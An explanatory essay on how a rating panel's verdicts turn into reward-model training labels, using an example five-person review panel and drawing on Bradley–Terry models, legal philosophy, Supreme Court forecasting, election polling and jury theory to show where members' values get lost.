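# Predicting what a group will decide versus learning what the group values

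## How a group's values become a verdict and a verdict becomes a training label

Committees, juries and panels of paid raters combine several people's judgments into one decision, and a machine-learning model trained on enough of these decisions can predict the next one. Suppose a company that runs an AI assistant has a five-person panel that reads the assistant's draft answers and passes or refuses each one by majority vote. After thousands of rulings, the company trains a model on the record to predict how the panel would rule on drafts the panel hasn't read. If the predictions are accurate, the company will want to use them in place of the panel, perhaps to screen more answers than five people could read, and later to train the next version of the assistant. It is then treating a prediction of what the panel decides as a measure of what its members want. But a model can predict nearly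 every ruling correctly and still be a poor guide to what the members want, because some of what they care about is lost in the steps that lead to a ruling.

### From values to a prediction

Suppose a user asks how to come off a prescribed sleeping pill, and the draft answer gives a week-by-week schedule of doses. One member of the panel cares most that people can get medical information without asking anyone's permission. Another cares most that nobody comes to harm by following a machine's advice. These are their values: what they want or think right, including how strongly they care. Each member judges the draft in the light of such values and reports the judgment by clicking "pass" or "refuse". An aggregation rule, which is any procedure that turns members' separate judgments into one result, then produces the group's verdict; here the rule is majority voting. The company stores the verdict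 as a label, and the model learns to predict the label from the text of the draft. Values can go missing at every link:

- Between values and judgment, a member may have no settled view that bears on the case and may put one together on the spot from whatever the wording of the draft brings to mind.
- Between judgment and report, the form may have no button for what the member thinks.
- Between reports and verdict, majority voting gives a member who is mildly in favour the same weight as one who is appalled.
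- Between verdict and label, the database may keep only the word "pass", so that a three-to-two split looks like a unanimous vote and nobody's reasons survive.
- Between label and prediction, the model has to fill in the cases the panel never saw, and it does so partly from patterns it absorbed in earlier training on other text.

Most research on training AI systems from human judgments has focused on the later steps of the process. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the earliest steps should be studied first. They say that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for such training, assumes that each rater has a preference about the response, that the rating task captures this preference, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree. Survey research gives reason to doubt the first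 two assumptions. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues barely correlated, which suggests that many of them had no opinion to report. And a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative may disagree with one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, even if both want the same things from an assistant.

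Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how much this matters, using two existing datasets of human ratings. Dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority's view on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. A group's verdict can therefore depend on people whose answers may not express a preference. But the verdicts that remain after filtering may be no closer to anyone's values, since a rater who answers inconsistently may be torn between two things she cares about.

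Many judgments are easier than this. A lecture by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares two one-sentence answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says that light interacts "with the atmosphere and stuff". Almost any panel would choose the first, for reasons its members would still endorse later. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that many rating tasks are like this. Judgments about harm, political neutrality, emotional support and similar matters are harder because people disagree or have never had to form a view.

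### What a reward model is

A reward model is trained on human judgments to score AI outputs, and developers later use those scores to train another model. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a final layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, as Lambert explains in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*. They can fit that number to rulings on one answer at a time, like the panel's passes and refusals. More often they use pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same question. Suppose the panel sometimes does this too, choosing which of two drafts the assistant should send.

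To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one option to another depend on the difference between their scores. If draft A has score a and draft B has score b, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, as the probability that the panel chooses A. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the panel's recorded choice. Here it is 0.31 if the panel chose A and 1.31 if it chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty, typically over hundreds of thousands of pairs.

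The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction at 0.73. The amount added can vary from one question to the next, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out, so a score of 3 for an answer about sleeping pills and 2 for an answer about tax does not mean that the panel thought better of the first. The formula is also an assumption about people, and Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". When members disagree, it must reduce their conflicting choices to one number. Fitting the score is therefore itself an aggregation rule, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues, and the panel did not choose that rule.

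The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the assistant's starting point. A simpler method, which needs no further training, is to have the assistant write, say, sixteen answers and send the one with the highest score. In both cases, the reward model first learned to predict the panel's rulings on drafts supplied by other people, and is now used to select the drafts. In another lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes the accuracy of a reward model as "a proxy for a proxy", because developers measure how well it classifies choices but care about how the trained assistant behaves.

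Many developers now use generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these models generalised better than Bradley–Terry models. NVIDIA still trained its generative reward model partly on human preference data, and its *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes RLHF with a newer generative reward model and newly collected preferences. A better reward model may make fewer mistakes when it scores answers, but it can't recover information about a group's values that was lost when those values became a verdict and the verdict became a label.

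### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) illustrates a more general form of this difficulty with an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It keeps milk in stock and finds new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner cannot resist Doritos when they are in the house, and so had been buying only a few small bags. The pantry's records show that the Doritos always get eaten, so it orders large bags, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry is excellent at predicting what its owner will eat, but it serves the owner so badly that they would hesitate to take it for free.

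Kleinberg and his co-authors define an inversion problem as one where the goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly, so it has to be inferred from the behaviour. The pantry's designers wanted to know what the owner prefers, but they measured what the owner eats. By "preferences", Kleinberg et al. mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. This definition gives the owner's considered choices more authority than their enjoyment of the crisps, and a reader who doubts that authority will see a smaller gap between what the owner eats and what the owner wants. But the gap would disappear only if the owner were wrong about their own regret.

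More data on what the pantry's owner eats will not show whether the owner regrets eating it. Suppose one owner loves Doritos and has no regrets, while another regrets every bag, and both empty whatever is in the cupboard. The pantry will predict both correctly after a year of observation, and with more confidence after ten, but the two records will still be the same, so no method that uses only the records can tell the owners apart. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare the situation to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to come back, and the crew can turn that time into a distance only because physics gives the speed of sound in water at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. With the wrong speed, more pings give a more precise wrong distance. Inferring values from human behaviour likewise requires an account of how mental states produce actions, or a separate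 measurement such as a survey, and even with these the answer may remain uncertain.

The review panel is more like their examples of expert judgment than like the pantry. An algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns to reproduce those diagnoses, including the mistaken ones, and some studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. In baseball, the rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call a shorter, wider, irregular oval. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, and training it on more calls would only make it match the oval more exactly. Anyone can see that error by comparing the calls with the rectangle. Advice on sleeping pills has no comparable standard, so a panel's verdicts could drift just as far from what its members think is right without anyone noticing.

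Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists ways in which the same thing can happen to people who label data for AI training: they tire over long sessions, their mood and the examples they have just seen affect their answers, and they may answer strategically. Suppose the panel refuses more drafts as the afternoon wears on, because a refusal is quicker to justify. If the company adds the time of day to the model's inputs, its forecasts will improve, but only because they now reflect the members' tiredness. Someone who wanted to recover the members' considered views would also record the time of day, but would use it to remove that effect. The corrected model would then be worse at forecasting the panel's actual rulings, so it would look inferior if judged on accuracy alone.

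### Equal accuracy and different rankings

A model can also go wrong on cases the panel has never considered, and its accuracy on past rulings is even less help there. Suppose every medical draft the panel refused named a dose and didn't advise seeing a doctor, while every draft it passed gave that advice and named no dose. One model has learned that naming a dose leads to refusal, and another that leaving out the advice does. Both predict the record perfectly, including any part the company held back for testing. Now the assistant produces two drafts of a new kind. Draft A names a dose and advises seeing a doctor, and draft B does neither. The first model ranks B higher, and the second ranks A higher. Two models can therefore predict a group's verdicts equally well but disagree about which unseen option would serve the group better, and we can't tell from their accuracy which one to follow.

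Real reward models behave this way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 of them for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs (the initial training on general text) that differed only in their random seed. The largest models were almost equally accurate on held-out judgments of helpfulness, averaging 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of sixteen answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the other runs also scored the chosen answers markedly lower than the model that had chosen them did, so the disagreement went beyond picking among answers that were about equally good.

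*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports a similar result. Ten reward models trained with the same data and settings gave widely varying scores to one plain answer about who created Superman. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, if the models used the Bradley–Terry formula, each could have a different zero point for the question, and part of the spread may mean nothing.

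The disagreement can also be about recognisable values. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token reply (a token is a word or part of a word) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. One-word replies are an artificial test, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found the same tendency across 54 versions of the question and traced it to the underlying language models. The difference between love and freedom therefore came from the choice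 of starting model, not from the people whose choices supplied the training data.

More data helps with this part of the difficulty. In Christian and colleagues' own training runs, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed as they added comparisons and closed at roughly 100,000 or more. With a third starting model, Qwen, a gap remained even then. The company in the example could do better by choosing its cases and asking the panel to rule on drafts A and B. The ruling would show whether the dose model or the advice model better predicts the panel's decisions. But if the five members ruled late in the day, on a form that asked only for "pass" or "refuse", both models could learn to predict the ruling perfectly and the company would still not know which draft the members, on reflection, would want the assistant to send.

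## Deciding what the verdict is supposed to stand for

Before the company can tell whether its model of the panel is any good, it has to decide what the panel's verdicts stand for. Take the sleeping-pill draft, with its schedule of doses, and say the panel passed it by three votes to two. The company could understand that result in at least four ways:

- The verdict is a ruling. The draft may go out because the panel passed it, whether or not the panel was right.
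- The verdict is evidence about a fact, such as whether the schedule is safe.
- The verdict is a summary of what five people separately prefer.
- The verdict is the position of the panel as a body, which has reasons of its own and has to square this decision with earlier ones.

Developers seldom say what a verdict is supposed to stand for, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the best-known papers on training from human feedback. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained this way, stated that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences. They counted it against applicants for the rating job if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them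 for agreement. Both companies could call the result human preference data, but a model that perfectly predicted OpenAI's data would have learned what the company's researchers wanted, while one that perfectly predicted Anthropic's would have learned what a crowd of hired raters thought.

### A ruling that settles the matter

In some disputes, reaching a decision matters more than reaching the right one. Reasonable people disagree about whether an assistant should give dose schedules to someone who hasn't seen a doctor, but the company has to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* summarises the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority's directive replaces the reasons for and against an action. Someone who reconsiders those reasons every time isn't accepting its authority.

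Coyne thinks raters can have this kind of authority, as a "mini-legislature", only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Five people whom the company hired and can overrule meet neither condition.

If a verdict is a ruling, predicting it can seem to be all anyone could want. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, came close to saying this about law in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He advised anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes used "the law" to mean "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", and he took a legal duty to be a prediction that people who do certain things will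 suffer for them by judgment of a court. On this account, a full set of correct predictions about the courts would be a complete statement of the law.

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher of law, replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this could at best describe what private people and their lawyers say about the law. He argues in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that it can't describe what a judge says. A judge deciding whether a contract binds the parties can't find out by predicting what the court will do, because she is the court. She could make any forecast come true by ruling that way, so a forecast gives her no reason to choose one ruling over another, and she needs a standard to apply. Hart makes the same point about punishment in an earlier chapter, *Persistent Questions*: the judge takes the rule as her guide and the breach of it as her justification, and it is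 irrelevant to her purposes that a spectator could use the rule to predict her behaviour.

Hart's best illustration is a game whose players keep score themselves until they appoint an official scorer. From then on "the score is what the scorer says it is", in the sense that nobody can challenge it. But the scorer is still supposed to apply a scoring rule and can apply it badly, so the rulings can be wrong even though they are final. If the only rule were the scorer's choice, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Good predictions usually depend on the rule too. We can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because we know the player accepts the rule about bishops.

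Whether the company's model is in the position of Holmes's bad man or Hart's judge depends on how the company uses it. When the assistant's developers run a draft through the model before submitting it to the panel, they are like a client consulting a lawyer. The panel will still rule, and its ruling will show whether the forecast was right. If the company instead lets the model decide which drafts go out, the model's output replaces the panel's ruling. That output can't turn out to be a false prediction, because there is no ruling left to predict, and it isn't an honest attempt to apply the panel's standard, because the company fitted the model to the panel's rulings.

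If the model matches the panel on every draft, users get the same treatment the panel would have given them, and for many purposes that may be enough. But this holds only while the panel would have kept ruling the same way, and a sitting panel can hear a new argument or admit that last month's ruling was a mistake. An exit poll that correctly predicted every election would still have no authority to choose the winners, and matching the panel's rulings likewise doesn't give the model the panel's authority.

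### What the court forecasters needed to know

Researchers have tested Holmes's idea of prophecy on the US Supreme Court, where nine justices decide by majority whether to affirm or reverse the ruling of a lower court. In 2004 Ruger, Kim and colleagues, in *The supreme court forecasting project*, reported a contest between a statistical model and legal specialists over every case argued in the term that began in October 2002. The same team, writing as Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, describes how it worked. The model drew on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It knew six things about each case:

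- which circuit the case came from
- its subject area
- what kind of party had brought it
- what kind of party opposed it
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the party bringing it had challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional

The researchers used these to build classification trees, which are chains of simple questions ending in a forecast. The 83 experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a justice, could read whatever they liked.

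The model predicted 75.0% of the 68 outcomes correctly, while the experts' predictions were right 59.1% of the time. The two were about equally accurate on the votes of individual justices, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. Much of the model's advantage came from Justice O'Connor's votes, which often decided the case and which the experts found harder to predict than any other justice's.

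The researchers call their model "essentially nonlegal" because it took no account of statutes, precedents or the Court's reasoning. Two cases from that term, both about the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, show the effect of this omission. The six facts the model used were the same in both cases, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She voted to reverse in the undergraduate case but to affirm in the law school case, because the law school reviewed each applicant individually while the undergraduate scheme awarded points automatically. The model's inputs did not record that difference. The experts also did better than the model on technical questions of court procedure, though there were only eight such cases. In one of them, all three experts predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a five-to-four reversal.

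One term is a small test, but Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a model that forecast some 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015, learning each time only from earlier terms. It used the parties, the court of origin, the issue, the timing of the case and each justice's record of reversing, dissenting and leaning left or right. It got 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of votes right, only modestly better than the 67.5% and 66.2% scored by a rule that guesses whichever result was more common over the previous ten terms. Katz and colleagues also found that their model's advantage over such simple rules dipped after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

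In *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (2011), Guimerà and Sales-Pardo asked whether an algorithm could predict a missing justice's vote without any information about the law or the case. Using the other eight votes and the Court's voting history, it predicted 83% of individual votes correctly, according to *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on using language models in legal disputes. The algorithm needed most of the votes first, so it couldn't have forecast a case in advance.

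These results lend some support to the American legal realists, who argued after Holmes that legal reasons usually leave more than one decision open, and that scholars would therefore learn more by studying what causes decisions than what justifies them. The support is limited, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the predictive success of the leading social-science models "feeble". The studies also don't show that the law made no difference to the justices, whose legal views may well correlate with the kinds of parties and issues the models recorded. But they show that a model can beat experts at forecasting a group's decisions while containing almost none of the reasons the group would give for them. A justice who wrote that she had reversed because of the circuit the case came from would have given no justification. Similarly, a reward model that predicts the panel well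 may rely on features of the drafts that the members would be embarrassed to cite as reasons.

### Evidence about a fact

Some questions have a correct answer however a panel votes, such as whether a schedule of doses would make someone ill. A panel is useful for these questions because several people are more likely to be right than one. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when an odd-numbered group votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and each member has the same chance of being right and errs independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If the chance is below one half, the majority does worse than a single member, and adding members makes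 it even less likely to be right.

With nine members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever five or more are. Adding up the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes gives

0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.733

or about 73%. A panel of five would manage 68%, and one of 101 about 98%. If each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time.

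When the members' mistakes are independent lapses, nothing in the text of a draft shows where they will occur, so a model can't learn to predict them. If the text does show whether the schedule is safe, the best forecast of the panel's verdict on every draft is the correct answer. A model that always made that forecast would be right about safety every time but match only 73% of the verdicts, while a model that somehow matched every verdict would be right about safety only 73% of the time.

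The result changes when members make the same errors. For example, one draft in five might be written so confidently that members tend to overlook a dangerous dose. If each member judges these drafts correctly only 20% of the time and the rest correctly 70% of the time, each member's overall accuracy is still 60%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each member is right | 60% | 60% |
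| The majority of nine is right | 73% | 72% |
| The best forecast from the text matches the verdict | 73% | 92% |
| The best forecast from the text is right about safety | 100% | 80% |

The panel hardly gets worse, but its mistakes now follow a pattern that a model can learn. The best forecaster learns to pass the confident, dangerous drafts, so it predicts the panel much better than before but is a worse guide to what is safe. Adding members doesn't help much, because the majority's accuracy levels off at 80% regardless of the panel's size. The size of the majority doesn't help identify these mistakes either, since large wrong majorities are normal on the confident drafts.

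Developers who treat verdicts as evidence therefore need members who know the subject and don't all make the same mistakes. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 paper as taking this approach, partly because the paper expresses hope for a "wisdom of the crowd" from varied raters. Coyne also argues that people in different situations notice different harms, which is a reason to want a diverse panel even when the question is factual. OpenAI's approach with InstructGPT is similar, but there the verdicts are evidence of what the company's own researchers would have decided. The researchers can check raters' answers against their own and overrule the wrong ones.

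### A summary of what members prefer

There may be no such fact about whether the reply should open with a few words of sympathy or go straight to the schedule. If three members want the sympathy and two don't, the two haven't made a mistake. Halpern and colleagues object that the usual methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a single truth. They draw instead on social choice theory, the mathematical study of turning individual preferences into collective decisions. This view is attractive because it keeps the verdict tied to the people whose values it represents, and it counts the two who lost as people who wanted something else.

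Coyne treats offensiveness this way. Whether an assistant may repeat the offensive words in a popular song depends on what the community finds offensive, and the community may be divided. If it is, the company should keep the percentage who objected, because the division is part of what it set out to measure. It also shouldn't judge the quality of the ratings by how much raters agree, although that check makes sense for questions of fact.

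A perfect predictor of majority verdicts would give the company very little of this, because a majority verdict doesn't show how large the split was or how much each member cared. A record of every member's choices would show the split, but inferring how much anyone cared from those choices would require further assumptions.

The panel's preferences may also differ from the public's. The arithmetic of the jury theorem applies here, with the share of the public that favours an option replacing each juror's chance of being right. If 60% of the public favours an option and the company draws five people at random, a majority of the five will oppose it almost a third of the time. A model could then be wrong about the public's preferences even if it had learned the panel's perfectly.

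Preferences can also depend on mistakes about facts. A member may like the draft only because she mistakenly believes the doses are safe, and a plain count of preferences gives her vote the same weight as if she were right.

### The view of the group itself

Courts and committees often claim to hold views as a body. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such claims can be literally true. On their account, an agent has beliefs and aims, acts on them, and keeps them in reasonable order, and a well-organised group can do all of this. Taking a majority vote on each question isn't enough, because majorities can endorse claims that contradict each other even when every member's own views are consistent, a result known as the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit proved that the same problem affects any voting rule that meets a few natural conditions,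 such as treating all members and all questions alike.

A group that has to stand by what it says must therefore let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others. Suppose the panel has published a policy that people with a prescription may have information about doses, and the policy covers the sleeping-pill draft. Three members dislike the draft, but the panel passes it because of the policy. The verdict expresses the panel's view, even though most members would have preferred a different verdict. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes are not just shorthand for its members' attitudes on the same question.

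One can accept this and still doubt that a group's view deserves much weight. A panel doesn't suffer when it loses an argument, and Pettit himself insists that groups should have only limited rights. The account also doesn't fit every panel. Five raters who never meet, give no reasons and don't know how earlier cases went have no joint position for a model to learn.

When a group has shared reasons for its decisions, a perfect predictor would predict the decisions without identifying the reasons, which are what commit the group to anything in the next case. Martin and colleagues recognised this limit in their own work. They observe that lawyers and policymakers care at least as much about the form the law takes as about who wins, and that a model could forecast the Court's choice of legal principle only if someone first devised a reliable way to code the arguments in past cases.

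### Finding out which reading applies

The company can usually find out what it means by a verdict by asking how it would react to results it hasn't yet seen.

- Could all five members agree and still be wrong? If so, the verdict is at least partly evidence about a fact, and the company should look for ways to check it that don't depend on the panel.
- Would the company send an answer it disliked because the panel had passed it? If it would, and if it chose the members fairly from the public, the verdict can be a ruling. If it would overrule them, the members are standing in for the company, and their verdicts are evidence of what the company would have decided.
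- If public opinion changed, should the verdict change with it? The safe dose of a sleeping pill stays the same, but what counts as offensive may not. Where the answer is yes, the verdict summarises preferences, and the company needs to know whose.
- Would a member be out of order if she voted against the panel's published reasons? If so, the panel has a position of its own, and a list of its conclusions leaves part of that position out.

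A company can sometimes answer yes to more than one of these. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's view that we have reason to comply with a jury both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. But a company that picks raters for agreeing with it, and corrects them when they don't, can't consistently claim to defer to their authority. Coyne warns that a company that claims this anyway may appear to pass responsibility for harmful answers to the raters while keeping control itself.

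Parts of a draft may also need different treatment, and Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment for each. For the sleeping-pill draft, pharmacists could check the doses, the company could settle the tone, and a representative panel could rule on whether to give such a schedule to someone who hasn't seen a doctor. Someone would still have to decide how much each judgment counts towards the final score, and the company would have to ask the same questions about that person's decision.

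## Asking members the right question

Small differences in how the company words its panel's form can change what the answers mean. A member gives her own judgment when she answers "Should we send this draft?", but she has to forecast how five people will vote when she answers "Will the panel pass this draft?" She will often give the same answer to both, so the company may not notice which question it has asked. But forecasts can predict the group's decision better than members' own judgments do, while being worse evidence of what anyone in the group wants.

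### Whom people support and who they think will win

Pollsters have asked voters both kinds of question for decades. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compares them using the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that typically interviews people a month before a presidential election. The survey asked respondents "Who do you think you will vote for in the election for President?" and, in ten elections between 1952 and 2008, which candidate they thought would win their state. Across 345 state races, 13,208 people answered both questions. Rothschild and Wolfers used the majority answer to each question to forecast the winner of each race.

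Asking people who would win identified the right candidate in 80.9% of the races, while asking how they would vote did so in 69.3%. In the 76 races where the two questions gave different answers, the one about who would win was correct about three-quarters of the time. People changing their minds before election day can't explain much of the gap, because asking them after the election how they had voted identified the winner in only 70.4% of races. A bigger problem was that the survey reached an average of just 38 people per state, so it often included too many of the loser's supporters.

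Someone who says who will win can draw on what she knows about other people's votes as well as her own. Rothschild and Wolfers model this as an informal poll: each respondent counts herself and some people she knows, and names whichever candidate is ahead. If the informal poll covers m people chosen at random, and the Democrat's true share of the vote is v, the chance that she expects the Democrat to win is roughly

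Φ(2√m × (v − 0.5))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here turns the size of a candidate's lead into a probability. A larger m makes expectations swing more sharply towards the true leader, so the researchers could estimate m from how sharply they swung in the survey. They got 11, meaning the respondent and ten others. But friends tend to vote alike, so each friend adds less information than a stranger would, and allowing for this raised the estimate to 20. This is the basis for their summary that voters answer "as if they had polled twenty of their friends". It is an estimate of how much information the answers contain, and nobody observed the respondents consulting their friends.

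The formula also shows why the expectation question works well with few respondents. If the Democrat has 55% of the vote, an m of 11 implies that about 63% of people expect the Democrat to win. The majority of a random sample of 38 people would then pick the right winner about 95% of the time if asked who will win, but only about 73% if asked how they will vote.

This exaggeration of the leader's advantage helps in picking winners but misleads about support. In 1984, 88% of respondents expected Ronald Reagan to beat Walter Mondale, while 60% intended to vote for Reagan and 59% of voters did. Reading the expectations as preferences would suggest that one voter in eight supported Mondale, when about two in five did.

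Rothschild and Wolfers also extracted accurate forecasts from samples heavily skewed towards one party. This is useful for forecasting, but a measure of what people want ought to change when different people answer. The expectations also reflected preferences, since about 71% of respondents expected their own candidate to carry the state. Psychologists have usually called this wishful thinking, but the researchers' model explains about half of the difference between the two parties' supporters without it, because each respondent's informal poll includes her own vote. An answer about who will win therefore mixes what the respondent knows about others with what she wants herself, and the answer alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

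The advantage of expectations is smaller in Britain. In *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck used British polls from 1950 to 2017. They fitted the same simple model separately to expectations and intentions, then used each version to forecast elections left out of the fitting. Across 230 months of polls before the eight elections from 1987 to 2017, the expectation model correctly predicted which party would win the most seats 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the intention model. Its average error in a party's share of seats was 3.9 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the intention model. Before the 2015 election, the expectation model was right in every month and the intention model in only 37% of them. But before Labour's victory in 1997, the expectation model was right in just 15% of months, compared with 62% for the intention model.

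Rothschild and Wolfers found a similar weakness in a separate collection of polls from several countries. In polls taken more than 180 days before an election, asking people who they expected to win identified the winner 48% of the time, while asking who they intended to vote for did so 63% of the time. People can share a mistaken view of one another, and asking more of them for a forecast won't correct it.

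A company that asks its raters "Which answer would most users prefer?" is asking an expectation question. Suppose the panel is again split three to two in favour of opening with a few words of sympathy, and all five members know roughly how the others feel. If asked what the panel prefers, all five will say sympathy. Their forecast is correct, but two members' disagreement is missing from the data. The company could avoid this by asking each member for her own view first, then for her forecast, and storing the answers separately.

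### Describing a draft and judging it

A question about the draft itself can also go wrong. To leave less room for prejudice, the company might ask members only to tick facts, such as whether the draft names a dose or leaves out advice to see a doctor, and let software apply its medical policy to the ticks. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that this gives the same result as asking people directly whether a policy has been broken, and found that the ticks led to harsher verdicts.

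The researchers wrote four simple rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, an apartment building's rule about dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited two groups of people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One group ticked the features present in each item without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any prohibited feature as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked features to explain why. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

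People who had read the rule found fewer violations. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Disagreement was greatest on borderline cases. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 63% of the meals that people found hard to classify. Telling people the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Whether people judged the violation before or after the features made no significant difference.

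Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a rule was broken. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is only inaccurate, but declaring that it breaks the building's rule could harm its owner. The experiment did not record motives, so this remains an interpretation. If it is right, the people who read the rule were acting on concern for the person they were judging, a value that the list of features could not capture.

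Models trained on the descriptions also predicted more violations than people found when judging directly. On average, training on descriptions instead of direct judgments reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, training on direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5 points, while using a larger language model improved it by 2.1. These comparisons treat the direct judgments as correct, which is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce how people apply a rule. If the company only wants to know whether a draft names a dose, it should ask for the description.

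Even a direct judgment about a rule doesn't show whether the person likes the rule. A tenant who would happily live next door to a Great Dane can still report that it breaks the building's policy. The company's form could ask any of these questions, and the resulting labels might all go into a column called "approved":

| Question on the form | What an honest answer shows |
|---|---|
| Does the draft name a dose? | How the member describes the text |
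| Does the draft break our medical policy? | How she applies a rule the company wrote |
| Should we send this draft? | Her own judgment of what to do |
| Will the panel pass this draft? | Her forecast of the group's vote |

Forms that also ask how strongly she feels can capture more of her values, but they give her more opportunities to exaggerate.

### Votes meant to change the result

Members may misreport their judgments even when they all want the same outcome. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show this with a model of a jury that can convict only if it is unanimous. Suppose there are six jurors, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and each juror forms a private impression of the evidence that is right 70% of the time. One juror thinks the defendant is innocent. Her vote makes a difference only if the other five vote to convict, because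 otherwise the defendant goes free whatever she does. If those five are voting on their impressions, the odds of guilt in that situation are

(0.7/0.3)⁵ × (0.3/0.7) = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

That calculation already includes her own impression of innocence, and the other five outweigh it, so she votes to convict. But the other jurors can reason the same way, and then she can no longer infer from their votes what she assumed she could. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, requiring unanimity can therefore lead to a high chance of convicting the innocent and of acquitting the guilty, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury.

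Some people do vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three and six people faced the same kind of choice. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The company would create the same incentive if it required all five members to pass a draft. A member with doubts about the doses could reason that her vote matters only if the other four see nothing wrong, and click "pass". A model trained on her votes would then learn that such drafts didn't worry her.

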